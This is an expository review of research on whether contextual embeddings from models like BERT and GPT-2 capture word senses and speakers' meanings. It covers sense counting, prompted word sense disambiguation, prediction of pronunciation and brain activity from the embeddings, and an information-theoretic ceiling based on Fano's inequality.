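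RAW-C's noun sentences would suit GPT-2, but Trott and Bergen tested only BERT and ELMo. Marques and colleagues mention a similar set of Spanish sentences with human ratings, by Rivière and colleagues (2025), but that work covers only BERT-type models. The best evidence for GPT-2 remains Scott and colleagues' experiment on homonyms. They did not compare the distances with human ratings, so their result does not show how GPT-2 ranks against BERT.

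In ordinary text, BERT has an advantage over GPT-2 because it uses the context on both sides of the target word. A fair comparison would remove that advantage, either by using only sentences where the clue comes before the target word or by cutting off BERT's input after it. It would also have to use each model's best layer, since the last four layers are a reasonable choice for BERT but a poor one for GPT-2.

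### Counting a word's senses

If uses of the same sense have similar vectors, one might be able to count a word's senses by counting groups of vectors. This would help psychologists study whether a word's number of senses affects how fast people recognise it, because dictionaries disagree about where to divide senses. People recognise words with several related senses faster than other words, while the results for words with unrelated meanings are mixed.

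Wilson and Marantz (2022), in *Contextual Embeddings Can Distinguish Homonymy from Polysemy in a Human-Like Way*, tried to tell the two apart for 182 English words. They took 1,000 occurrences of each word from Wikipedia and averaged each occurrence's vectors over the layers of BERT. They then reduced each averaged vector from 768 numbers to two and used a program to find dense groups, which they counted as senses. They ran the program again on the most central points of those groups and counted the resulting larger groups as separate meanings.

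They compared the sense and meaning counts with how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. People responded faster to words with more senses and slower to words with more meanings, as some earlier studies had found. Both counts improved the prediction of response times, though the evidence was weaker for senses (p = 0.05) than for meanings (p = 0.01). The number of senses in WordNet did not significantly improve the prediction.

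This is weaker support for the title than it seems. The counts for many single words are plainly wrong as counts of meanings:

| Word | WordNet senses | Senses counted from BERT | Meanings counted from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| cricket | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| novel | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| lung | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| custard | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The BERT-based counts give "cricket" one meaning, although it is a standard homonym, meaning both an insect and a sport, and they give "lung" eight. Across all the words, the correlation between BERT's sense counts and WordNet's was only 0.26. The number of meanings could never exceed the number of senses, so the two predictors are linked, and linked predictors can take opposite signs in the same analysis for statistical reasons alone. The groups probably reflect the variety of subjects in which Wikipedia uses a word, and that variety may well affect how quickly people recognise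 it.

Reducing the vectors to two numbers may also have distorted the groups. Marques and colleagues warn that a flat map can look well or badly separated whatever the full vectors are like. Their toolkit uses all the numbers and does not search for groups, since the researcher sorts the occurrences by subject beforehand. For each occurrence, the toolkit then calculates a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

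Here a is the average cosine distance to the other occurrences in the same group and b is the average distance to the other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means the groups are not separated. The toolkit compares only two groups at a time, because with three or more the usual formula uses only the distance to the nearest other group. Two similar subjects would then lower each other's scores and make a third look unusually distinct. The manual reports no results for particular models.

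Varvara and colleagues used a simpler measure, Ethayarajh's self-similarity. They took 90 French nouns derived from verbs, such as *gouvernement* and *glissade*. Many such nouns can refer either to an action or to its result, as "building" can in English. They counted the types of meaning each noun can have, once from dictionaries and once by labelling 50 occurrences by hand. They extracted the vectors of the same 50 occurrences from FlauBERT, a French version of BERT.

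Nouns with only one meaning tended to have higher self-similarity. The best model explained about 27% of the variation, but it also used the noun's suffix as a predictor. The researchers tried all 12 layers with several ways of classifying meanings, and the effect appeared mostly in layer 9. Surprisingly, self-similarity predicted the number of meanings listed in the dictionary better than the number found in the occurrences that the vectors came from, for which the results were marginal at best.

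Varvara and colleagues suggest this may be because the vectors reflect FlauBERT's training as well as the sampled sentences. They also trained a classifier to tell from an occurrence's vector whether it had a given type of meaning. The classifier was right 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 89.4% for always giving the more common answer, so it made only about a sixth fewer errors.

Other evidence suggests that the vectors do not fall into distinct groups. Haber and Poesio's survey describes work by David Yenicelik, Florian Schmidt and Yannic Kilcher, who found that the senses in BERT blend into one another and are closely tied to sentiment and grammar. *Meaning Modulations and Stability in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference abstract by Günther, Bianchi and colleagues, describes BERT's vectors as having a stable core for each word, with systematic shifts that depend on the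 sentence. The shifts are not limited to separate senses.

Perhaps the hardest test is to discover senses in text where they occur at realistic frequencies. According to Marques and colleagues, Anna Mosolova and her co-workers tried this in 2025 on data from SemCor. No fully automatic method of grouping vectors did better than putting all of a word's occurrences into one group, and neither did a language model asked to do the grouping. One sense usually accounts for most of a word's occurrences, so a single group is a strong baseline.

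### Asking a model instead of reading its vectors

Researchers can now give a language model a sentence with one word marked, list the word's WordNet definitions, and ask the model to pick one. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models this way. The best model got 95.6% right, and the three best families of models were too close to rank. In a test from early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 83% right, level with the best systems trained specially for the task and well below a human expert.

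Asking a model to choose a definition is a different measurement from comparing its word vectors. The model's answer depends on its last vectors at the end of the prompt, after it has processed the whole sentence and all the definitions. The vector for "bank" holds only what the model had computed at that word, in one layer. A GPT-type model can therefore answer correctly about "The bank was steep" even if its vector for "bank", computed before it reads "steep", does not separate the senses. A clear separation between vectors also does not show that the model uses it to answer.

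The vectors themselves can do very well after training for the task. Philippov and colleagues trained Glite LENS, a model with 298 million parameters that, like Blevins and Zettlemoyer's, matches a vector for the word to a vector for each definition. The table shows how it and other systems scored on two versions of the test. The 2022 version came from an earlier correction of the labels. For the 2026 version, three lexicographers reviewed the doubtful items, which led to 211 changed labels and the removal of 56 questions with no right answer.

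| System | How it chooses a sense | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSeC (2021) | a transformer trained for the task | 83.0 | |
| GPT-4o | answers a prompt | 83.2 | |
| Glite LENS (2026) | matches vectors | 87.4 | 90.5 |
| Best model in 2026 | answers a prompt | | 95.6 |

On the 2026 labels, the trained vectors score about five points below the best prompted model. The true gap may be slightly larger, because a model that helped correct the test also labelled Glite LENS's training data. The vectors are far cheaper, at about 13 cents per million words. Training pulled them towards the definitions, whereas the earlier studies used vectors from BERT and GPT-2, which learned only to predict text.

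Philippov and colleagues used current language models to relabel SemCor, then retrained ConSeC and two other older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. Mistakes in the original labels therefore caused some of the earlier methods' failures, and must also have affected nearest-example methods, which copy the label of a single occurrence.

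Prompting involves choices comparable to choosing a layer. In the 2025 test of GPT-4o and other models, changing the wording of the prompt changed the score by about five points, and the order of the definitions also mattered. The multiple-choice format helps too, because it gives the model the possible senses. *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on word senses in historical languages, summarises the studies of 2023 to 2025, in which larger models did better but even the strongest made mistakes on rare senses.

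*Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) avoids lists of definitions by giving models two sentences containing "just" and asking whether the word is used in the same way in both. The researchers compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, which yields a graded answer. As a check, they also tried "bat" and "bank", and the models separated their senses clearly. This method is closer to WiC, but it still measures the model's response to a question, not the position of the word's vector.

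The remaining errors depend partly on what counts as a sense. On the hardest questions, Philippov and colleagues' three lexicographers reached an agreement of only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging closely related senses raised both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy. Before merging, the best model the researchers tested was significantly below the range of agreement among the experts. After merging, it was statistically level with the experts under three of the four ways of merging.

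In a 2026 competition, systems predicted how plausible people find a given meaning of a homonym, from 1 to 5, instead of choosing a single right answer. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) describes each item as a short story in which three sentences set the scene, the next contains the homonym, and an ending may point to one of its meanings. The paper compares embedding methods, fine-tuning and prompting at predicting these ratings. According to *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), the data contain 3,864 stories with five ratings each.

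One score is a rank correlation with the average rating, as in RAW-C. The other is the share of predictions that fall within one standard deviation of that average, so the items people disagree on most are the easiest to get right. If five people rate a meaning 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is close to 2, so predictions of 2, 3 and 4 all count as correct.

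## Do the vectors track what speakers had in mind when they spoke?

Researchers cannot observe what a speaker had in mind, so they test the vectors indirectly, mostly through pronunciation. A word's pitch and length vary each time someone says it. If the speaker's meaning causes some of that variation, and GPT-2's vector for that use of the word approximates the meaning, the vector should help predict its pitch and length.

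The vectors predict pronunciation, but much of their success comes from identifying the word. They can also reflect other things that affect the voice, such as who is talking or which word came just before. Even with the best controls so far, a small effect remains that depends on the particular occurrence of the word. It is unclear how much of that effect comes from meaning.

### Words that ought to sound the same

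Standard theories of speaking allow meaning little effect on pronunciation. In the psychologist Willem Levelt's model, a speaker starts with a concept, selects the word for it and retrieves that word's sound pattern, which guides the movements of the mouth. "Wait" and "weight" have the same sound pattern, so they should sound the same apart from random variation and the effects of context.

Gahl (2008), in *Time and Thyme Are not Homophones*, examined about 90,000 occurrences of homophones in recorded American telephone calls. Common words such as "time" had shorter durations than rarer homophones such as "thyme", even after allowing for speaking rate and for how predictable the word was from its neighbours. The obvious explanation was that speakers retrieve common words more easily and have more practice in saying them.

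Gahl and Baayen (2024), in *Time and thyme again*, offered an explanation based on meaning. They represented each word by a static vector and used the Discriminative Lexicon Model, which learns direct connections between the numbers in a word's vector and its sounds, to calculate how strongly the word's meaning supports its form. They found that words with more support lasted longer, even after controlling for frequency and predictability. Stein and Plag (2021), in *Morpho-Phonetic Effects in Speech Production*, reported a similar pattern for English derived words, which are formed by adding a prefix or suffix.

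A static vector is the same for every use of "time", so Gahl and Baayen's result concerns the word's general meaning. It cannot show whether someone thinking of a deadline says "time" differently from someone thinking of a prison sentence. There are hints that differences this fine exist. According to work reviewed in *The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin*, speakers pronounce "like" differently depending on its function in the sentence. A final "s" also tends to last longer when it is part of the word, as in "bus", than when it marks a plural.

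Listeners can use some of these differences. In *Direct cueing of word identity through word duration*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) played Mandarin speakers a sentence containing two homophones, such as *jùzi* "sentence" and *jùzi* "saw", and asked which order the words came in. The two homophones were partly masked by noise and had identical recordings, except that the one for the more common word was 25% shorter. Participants tended to match the shorter recording with the more common word, even when noise of the same length replaced the speech. So length alone can help listeners identify a word. But the difference in length reflected word frequency, which is a property of the word type, so the result is not evidence about shades of meaning within one word.

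### Smoothing pitch curves from conversation

Most of the work with contextualised embeddings concerns pitch in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words. A syllable has one of four tones (high, rising, dipping or falling) or a neutral tone, and a two-syllable word combines two of these. In conversation, the melody of a single word varies widely from one occurrence to the next, although textbooks give all words with the same combination of tones the same melody.

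The recordings come from a corpus of Taiwan Mandarin that the linguist Janice Fon compiled in 2004. It contains 30 hours of speech from unstructured interviews with 55 people, 31 women and 24 men aged 20 to 60. *Word-specific tonal realizations in Mandarin*, by Chuang, Bell and others, covers 3,778 occurrences of about 50 words with a rising tone followed by a falling one, such as *xuéxiào* ("school").

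Raw pitch measurements are hard to compare. Long words have more measurements than short ones, women's voices are usually higher than men's, and voiceless consonants leave gaps because the vocal folds do not vibrate during them. Chuang and colleagues therefore put every word on a time scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a generalised additive model, a form of regression in which effects can be curves instead of straight lines. The model represents each observed melody as a sum of curves, including one for the speaker's gender, one for the individual speaker and one for the tones of the neighbouring syllables. Adding these curves gives a smooth curve without gaps, from which the researchers took 50 equally spaced values.

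They then added a component for the word itself. This improved the fit by 6,795 points on AIC, a measure that penalises complicated models and on which a difference of 10 is already strong evidence. Six properties of the word's consonants and vowels together improved it by only 4,938. This does not yet show that meaning has an effect, because the word component also covers every fact about the word's sound, including any that the six properties miss.

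Predicting pitch from a word's sense instead of the word itself gives a more direct test. Chuang and colleagues labelled the senses with an automatic tagger and kept the 3,458 occurrences whose senses were common enough to analyse. Senses improved the fit by 6,443 points, compared with 6,078 for words. The pitch curves for the negative *bú yào* differed visibly between prohibitions and advice against something. But on occurrences left out of the fitting, senses did not predict pitch reliably better than words. Most of the words had only one sense in the data, so distinguishing senses could have helped with only a few.

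Jin, Ernestus and Baayen (2025), in *A new kid on the block*, repeated the analysis on one-syllable words, which tend to have more senses. Word sense again fitted the existing data better than word identity, but it predicted new occurrences less well than word identity did, and no better than a model with neither. The researchers note that automatic sense labels are unreliable for such words and that many senses have few examples, so the test is too weak to give a clear negative result.

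Their comparison of homophones is more suggestive. Taiwanese writers use one character for *nǐ* ("you") when they address a man and another when they address a woman, although dictionaries give both the same pronunciation. In the fitted curves, the feminine form starts at a higher pitch. Meaning could be affecting pitch, or people may speak differently to men and women.

English words may also have characteristic pitch patterns. In *Do words sing their own tunes?* (2023), Chuang, Baayen and Bell compared Mandarin with English two-syllable words stressed on the first syllable and found that pitch movements were generally larger in Mandarin.

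### Predicting the curve from the vector

To connect the curves with GPT-2, Chuang and colleagues arranged the occurrences' vectors, each with 768 numbers, as the rows of a table S, put the matching pitch curves in the rows of a table C, and looked for a table of weights W such that

S W ≈ C

The least-squares solution is W = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀC, the same calculation as in ordinary regression with several outcomes. Each point on a predicted curve is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the occurrence's vector.

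To illustrate the prediction and scoring, suppose each vector has two numbers and each curve has three points, with weights of (−1, 1, 0) for the first number and (0, −1, 1) for the second. An occurrence of *xuéxiào* with the vector (0.9, 0.2) then gets the predicted curve 0.9 × (−1, 1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −1, 1), or (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2). The researchers look for the real curve closest to this prediction.

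| | Start | Middle | End | Squared distance from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This occurrence of *xuéxiào* | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.50 |
| Another occurrence of *xuéxiào* | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| An occurrence of *wénhuà* ("culture") | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 4.34 |

The closest curve belongs to a different occurrence of *xuéxiào*, but the prediction still counts as correct because only the word has to match.

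By this rule, between 35% and 40% of the predictions for new occurrences were correct, compared with 3.5% when the researchers shuffled the word labels. Predicting the vector from the pitch curve instead gave about 30% with a linear mapping and over 50% when they added a neural network. These scores are high for a method whose only information about consonants and vowels comes from the smoothed pitch. The researchers conclude that speakers could in principle learn this connection between meaning and pitch. They also state that their method predicts at the level of word types, not single occurrences.

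The study of Taiwan Mandarin tones from the same year extended this to all 20 tone patterns of two-syllable words, using 4,283 occurrences. It compared three ways of smoothing the curves. The first fitted each occurrence separately, which stays closest to what the speaker did but keeps all the measurement noise. The second gave every occurrence of a word the same curve. The third gave each occurrence its own curve, based on the word, the speaker, the speech rate, the neighbouring tones and other factors. Jin and colleagues' 2025 study of one-syllable words also compared three kinds of smoothing, each using more information than the last. The table shows the share of predictions that matched the right word.

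| Words | What the smoothing used | Occurrences in training | New occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two syllables | each occurrence alone | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Two syllables | one curve per word | 23.5% | 15.1% |
| Two syllables | word, speaker and circumstances | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| One syllable | speaker and circumstances | about 3% | about 3% |
| One syllable | the same, plus the tone | 6.4% | 5.8% |
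| One syllable | the same, plus the word | 18.2% | 10.2% |

Always guessing the commonest word would score 1.3% on the two-syllable words and 3.4% on the one-syllable words.

The two-syllable study, *The realization of tones in spontaneous spoken Taiwan Mandarin*, says that GPT-2's vectors "must diverge from the meanings that the individual speakers had in mind", because they reflect a vast amount of text that differs from the speakers' own experience of the language. The researchers expected the smoothing with speaker and circumstances to do worse the further the vectors were from the speakers' intentions. It did about half as well as the smoothing that gave each word a single curve, and they suggest that the vectors may not be precise enough to match individual occurrences.

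### How much a list of words could explain

With one curve per word, every occurrence of *xuéxiào* has the same target in both the training and test data, so a good score cannot be evidence that the vectors match what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. A list that gave each word its curve would score 100%, whereas the vectors scored 15.1%.

When each occurrence kept its own curve, the score was 1.4%, barely above the 1.3% for always guessing the most common word. Noise in the recordings and pitch measurements probably explains much of this failure, and the other methods reduce that noise by pooling many occurrences. But the results for one-syllable words show the same pattern, with accuracy staying close to the guessing rate until the smoothing uses the tone and rising again when it uses the word.

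Chuang and colleagues also tried smoothing based on properties of the consonants and vowels instead of the word. The vectors then did somewhat worse, but still far better than chance. This only partly removes the problem, because the six properties together nearly identify which of the 50 or so words a curve belongs to.

Another problem is that the linear mapping has 768 weights for every point on the curve, while there are only about 50 words in Chuang and colleagues' data and 95 in the study of one-syllable words. The mapping can therefore send each word's average vector to almost any curve. If we swapped the curves of *xuéxiào* and *wénhuà* throughout the data, least squares should be able to learn the wrong pairing nearly as well as the right one. Success with new occurrences of familiar words therefore does not show that words with similar meanings have similar melodies.

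Leaving whole words out of the training data would test that claim. In all these studies, every word in the test data also occurs in training. Another useful control would be to exchange the curves of whole words, as in the example, and check whether accuracy falls.

A further result is weaker than it looks. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words with each of the 20 tone patterns and put each average through the mapping. The predicted curves resembled the patterns' average curves, with correlations of 0.69, 0.82 and 0.78 for the three kinds of smoothing. But a linear mapping turns the average of a set of vectors into the average of the predictions for them, and least squares fits those predictions to the observed curves. If the mapping fits its training data at all, much of the resemblance follows from the arithmetic.

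Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that sentence structure, emotion and other influences they did not measure might produce what looks like an effect of meaning. They think this unlikely because each word occurs many times in varied circumstances, so these influences should average out. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that words have their own melodies, but averaging cannot remove such influences from a single occurrence.

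### Shuffling the vectors within each word

The within-word permutation test addresses this directly, since the shuffled vectors still identify the word but no longer belong to the right occurrence. Jin, Ernestus and Baayen (2026), in *Using embeddings to predict spoken word duration and pitch*, ran it on one-syllable words from the same corpus. They predicted word and vowel duration, using about 7,470 occurrences of 102 words, and the shape of the pitch curve, using 6,118 occurrences of 93 words. They report the correlation between predicted and real durations. For pitch, they report the share of predictions whose nearest curve belonged to the same word, as in the earlier studies. The table gives the results for new occurrences.

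| | Real vectors | Shuffled within each word | Shuffled across all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word duration (correlation) | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.000 |
| Vowel duration (correlation) | 0.366 | 0.309 | −0.011 |
| Pitch shape (share correct) | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.026 |

The vectors carried information about word duration beyond the identity of the word. The squared correlations suggest that, roughly, the real vectors account for 16% of the variation in duration and vectors shuffled among occurrences of the same word account for 12%. Any occurrence of the word would therefore provide nearly three quarters of what the vectors explain, and about four percentage points depend on using the vector from the right occurrence.

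Duration is also a cleaner measurement than pitch. The researchers predicted the raw durations, so smoothing could not add information about the word to the prediction target, as it does with pitch curves.

For pitch, the shuffled vectors did slightly better than the real ones, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.057). This result doesn't support the conclusion of Jin and colleagues' 2025 study that meaning and pitch are linked at the level of individual occurrences. However, the test was unlikely to detect such a link, because a prediction counts as correct if the nearest curve comes from any occurrence of the right word. A mapping that also captured the differences between occurrences would score almost no higher. Measuring the distance between each predicted curve and that occurrence's own curve would have been a fairer test.

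Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026) made the same criticism of nearest-neighbour scoring in *Letters hide the truth from our eyes* and used a different measure. They studied 35 pairs of English homophones, such as "wait" and "weight", in American television news, with 200 occurrences of each word. For each occurrence they made a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. They stretched or squeezed every spectrogram to 50 time steps and divided it into 21 frequency bands, giving 1,050 numbers, which they reduced to 50.

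The researchers first checked that the homophones differ in sound. A simple classifier identified the right pair out of 35 from the sound 79% of the time, and the right word out of 70 for 51% of occurrences. If it had identified pairs equally well but guessed between the two members, it would have scored about 40%. The homophones differ in more than length. With all duration information removed, the classifier still chose the right member of a pair 62.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% when it had only duration. For example, the vowel starts later in "wait" than in "weight".

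For the within-word test, Tseng and colleagues used English GPT-2 vectors and a separate linear mapping for each pair. They divided the total squared length of the predicted vectors by that of the real ones. This ratio is larger when a mapping finds a more consistent relation between vectors and sounds. They then shuffled the vectors within each word 30 times to see what ratio would arise by chance. The ratio exceeded the chance range for 33 of the 35 pairs when they predicted sound from vectors, but for only 12 when they predicted vectors from sound.

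Tseng and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a recording contains much that the vectors lack, such as the speaker's habits and mood, which makes a mapping that starts from the sound less accurate. They describe the match as weaker for individual occurrences than for word types. Even so, a result for 33 of 35 pairs is better evidence than the duration study alone that something in an occurrence's vector is connected with how the speaker said it.

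### What else the vectors contain

A connection between the vector for an occurrence of a word and how that occurrence sounds need not come from meaning. Jin and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to find out what other information their vectors contained. The classifiers identified the correct word, out of 102, for 96% of occurrences, and the correct speaker, out of 55, for 64%. Always naming the most frequent speaker would have been right 4% of the time. GPT-2 had only the transcript, so the information about speakers must have come from what people said. Speakers talked about different subjects, and people differ in how they use function words.

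This matters for the result on duration because some people talk faster than others. If a vector identifies the speaker, it also carries some information about how long that person's words tend to last. Shuffling among all occurrences of a word breaks this link along with any link to meaning. Shuffling only among one speaker's occurrences of a word would preserve the link to the speaker. This is feasible for the most common words in this corpus, because the researchers sampled about four occurrences of each from every speaker.

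The vectors also predicted local speech rate, with a correlation of 0.305. Because this is lower than the 0.366 for duration, Jin and colleagues infer that the vectors relate to word duration more through meaning than through tempo. The comparison is not quite fair, since most of the 0.366 survives shuffling and so comes from the identity of the word. Tempo would only need to explain the remaining four percentage points of variation. Speech rate and duration had a correlation of 0.39, so if tempo were the only route from the vectors to duration, the expected correlation would be about 0.305 × 0.39, or 0.12, which corresponds to 1.4% of the variation. The measured speech rate therefore probably does not account for all four points, though this estimate is crude and speaker identity could contribute in other ways.

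Jin and colleagues also report that classifiers could not predict pauses from the vectors. They were right 68% of the time about whether a pause followed the word, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 72% of the time. This gives some reassurance that pauses do not explain the result. But the part-of-speech classifier also did worse than guessing, at 16% against 20%. This is odd because the researchers assigned one part of speech to each word type, so a method that can identify the word should also be able to recover its part of speech. The problem may be the classifier rather than the vectors, and the same could be true for pauses.

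Predictability could also explain the results of both studies. People shorten words that the preceding text makes predictable, and GPT-2 is trained to predict words from the preceding text. Its vectors could therefore reflect how expected a word was in its context, which is a fact about the wording and not necessarily about what the speaker meant. Gahl's 2008 study allowed for predictability when comparing "time" with "thyme", but the within-word test on duration does not.

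An even simpler possible explanation is the sound of the preceding word. Someone who says "wait" after "to" starts with their lips already rounded, but after "can't" they do not. Tseng and colleagues computed each vector from only the target word and the four words before it, and the last of those four directly affects how the target begins. This alone could produce an alignment between vectors and spectrograms across occurrences of the same word. The researchers controlled for pauses and speaking rate when they compared the spectrograms of "wait" and "weight", but the within-word test uses the spectrograms themselves. Shuffling only among occurrences that follow the same word would remove this explanation.

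None of these explanations excludes an effect of meaning, and several could operate together.

### Recordings from the brain

Brain activity just before a word is spoken is closer to the speaker's intention than the sound of the word is. In 2024 Zaid Zada and colleagues at Princeton published a study of five pairs of epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. Each pair talked freely, face to face, while the electrodes recorded both patients' brain activity. The researchers took a GPT-2 vector for each word and used linear models to predict the signal at each electrode from these vectors, at a series of moments before and after the word began.

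The vectors predicted activity in the speaker's brain before the speaker said the word, and the corresponding pattern appeared in the listener's brain after the word. The contextualised vectors accounted for the match between the two brains better than descriptions of the words' grammar or the mouth movements used to say them. Zada and colleagues conclude that the vectors can serve as a numerical model of the meanings that two people share in conversation.

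Prediction before a word begins would be expected if the vectors represent something about the message, because speakers choose words before saying them. But each vector also identifies its word, so the prediction could reflect the choice of "coffee" without reflecting anything more specific that the speaker had in mind. A within-word permutation test would help to tell these possibilities apart.

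In another 2024 study, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues from the same research group recorded brain activity in patients listening to a podcast. They tested the mapping from vectors to brain activity on words that were not in its training data. The vectors still predicted activity in a language area at the front of the brain, and contextualised vectors did so better than static ones. A mapping that had only memorised one response per word would have failed this test. The Mandarin studies lack this control, but Goldstein's participants were listening, so the result does not concern what a speaker intended.

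In 2025 Goldstein's team moved on to everyday conversation, using about 100 hours of recordings from four patients. They took vectors from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which processes sound as well as words. These vectors can contain tone of voice, which is missing from GPT-2's input. The mapping from vectors to brain activity made successful predictions for conversations not used to train it.

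Critics argue that such predictions can succeed for the wrong reasons. Brain signals at neighbouring moments are similar, so if researchers assign moments at random to training and test sets, a model can score well by exploiting closeness in time. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple feature recording only this closeness outperformed the language models in the data they reanalysed. Their data came from people reading and listening, so the criticism does not refute the conversation studies, but it shows that such studies should not split their recordings at random.

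Inés Schönmann and colleagues raised a problem in 2025 that bears more directly on brain activity before a word. Neighbouring words in a text are related, so the vector for one word contains information about the words before it. Schönmann's team found that vectors could "predict" the sound of a recording before a word began, although a recording cannot anticipate anything. In a conversation, the brain may still be responding to the words the speaker has just said when the next word is due. GPT-2's vector for that next word reflects the same preceding words, so it could match the brain activity even if it had no connection with what the speaker was about to say.

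## How much of a speaker's meaning can the words alone carry?

In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell published a mathematical limit on how often anyone can work out a speaker's meaning from the words alone. The limit applies to every vector that a program could compute from an utterance, however large the model. The studies of pronunciation and brain activity tested particular vectors, so a weak result could mean only that GPT-2's vectors are poor.

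### Uncertainty in bits

The proof uses four variables. M is the meaning the speaker intends, U is the utterance, and C is the context, such as the place and what the speakers know about each other. Z is a representation of the utterance, for example a vector from a language model. Cheng and Cotterell assign a probability to each combination of meaning, utterance and context.

The uncertainty that remains about M for someone who has only the words is the conditional entropy of M given U:

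H(M | U) = −Σ p(m, u) × log₂ p(m | u)

The sum runs over all meanings m and utterances u. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of an even choice between two possibilities. An even choice among four has two bits of uncertainty. The encyclopaedia article *Mutual information* explains entropy with a guessing game, in which a player who asks the best possible yes/no questions needs, on average, between H and H + 1 of them to find the answer. Conditional entropy is an average over utterances (Roch and Fang, 2021). If half of all utterances are perfectly clear and the other half leave two bits, H(M | U) is one bit.

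Suppose a café serves five kinds of coffee, and people who ask "Do you fancy a coffee?" have an espresso in mind half the time and a cappuccino the other half. The question then leaves one bit of uncertainty about which drink the speaker means.

### What context can resolve

Context may settle some of that uncertainty, so Cheng and Cotterell split it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

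H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the speaker's meaning M that remains for a listener who has both the words U and the context C. Cheng and Cotterell call this the irreducible part. The conditional mutual information I(M; C | U) is the amount by which the context reduces uncertainty about the meaning for a listener who already has the words.

Suppose the speaker always means a cappuccino in the morning and an espresso in the afternoon. A listener who knows the time then has no uncertainty left, so context supplies the whole bit. If the speaker keeps to this habit only 89% of the time, about half a bit of uncertainty remains, and context supplies the other half. In both cases, a reader of the transcript who doesn't know the time still has one full bit of uncertainty.

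The split depends on what C includes. If the listener also remembers that the speaker just complained about milk, the "irreducible" half bit shrinks.

### From uncertainty to a ceiling

In the 1950s, Robert Fano derived an inequality that sets a limit on accuracy for a given level of uncertainty. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains it as a pair of questions.

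Suppose there are n possible meanings and a listener's guess is right with probability p. Somebody who has only the guess wants to find the real meaning, and first asks whether the guess is right. That question carries H₂(p) bits of uncertainty, where

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, there are n − 1 meanings left, and the uncertainty among them is at most log₂(n − 1). Therefore

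H(M | guess) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(n − 1)

The listener made the guess from the words, so the guess cannot leave less uncertainty than the words do. H(M | U) is therefore no larger than H(M | guess), and rearranging gives Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

Since p appears on both sides of the inequality, one has to search for the largest value that satisfies it. With five meanings, log₂(n − 1) is 2. If there is one bit of uncertainty, an accuracy of 0.9 is impossible because the right-hand side is 0.73. The two sides are equal at 0.83, which is the highest possible accuracy.

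The ceiling can be far above what anyone could achieve. Here are two ways for one bit of uncertainty to arise with five coffees:

| Probabilities of the five coffees | Uncertainty | How often the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 for one, about 0.04 for each of the others | 1 bit | 83% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 50% |

A listener can reach the ceiling only when the wrong answers are all equally likely. In the café, the choice is between an espresso and a cappuccino, so the best guess is right half the time. The ceiling is higher than that because the formula also counts three coffees that nobody has in mind. With only the two possible meanings counted, the undivided form of the inequality gives exactly 0.5. Ho and Verdú, in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, point out that, in general, Fano's inequality is not necessarily tight once the probabilities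 of the possible answers are fixed, and they derive a sharper bound for that case.

Fano's inequality is useful when one knows or can estimate only the total uncertainty about the meaning. Someone who knew how likely each meaning was for each utterance wouldn't need it, because they could always guess the most likely meaning and calculate exactly how often that succeeds.

Textbooks often give a simpler version, which replaces H₂(p) with its maximum of one bit and n − 1 with n. In the coffee example, this version gives a ceiling of 1, which rules nothing out. Cheng and Cotterell make a similar simplification when they extend the theorem to infinitely many meanings, so their extension rules nothing out unless more than one bit of uncertainty remains.

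### Why the ceiling applies to any vector

A program computes Z from the utterance, and a classifier then computes its guess from Z. Neither step has access to anything about the speaker that was not in the words. Information theorists call the resulting rule the data processing inequality, which TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* puts as "no processing can create information". In symbols:

H(M | U) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ H(M | guess)

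Better training can help a vector capture more of a speaker's meaning by making the information in the words easier to use, but it cannot raise the limit that the words set on how much can be captured.

This argument applies as much to a person reading a transcript as to a neural network, even if that person knows the language perfectly. So although the paper's title refers to learning language from text, the theorem limits what anyone can infer from an utterance, not what a model can learn from a corpus.

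The ceiling also depends on which aspect of meaning M stands for. In the coffee question, it may be low if M is the drink the speaker has in mind, but it is probably close to 1 if M is the invitation.

In principle, GPT-2's vector at the last position of a text loses none of the text's words. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in models of this type, two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at that position. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when training starts from random parameters, as it normally does. They also compared the vectors of different texts billions of times in six language models and found no two the same.

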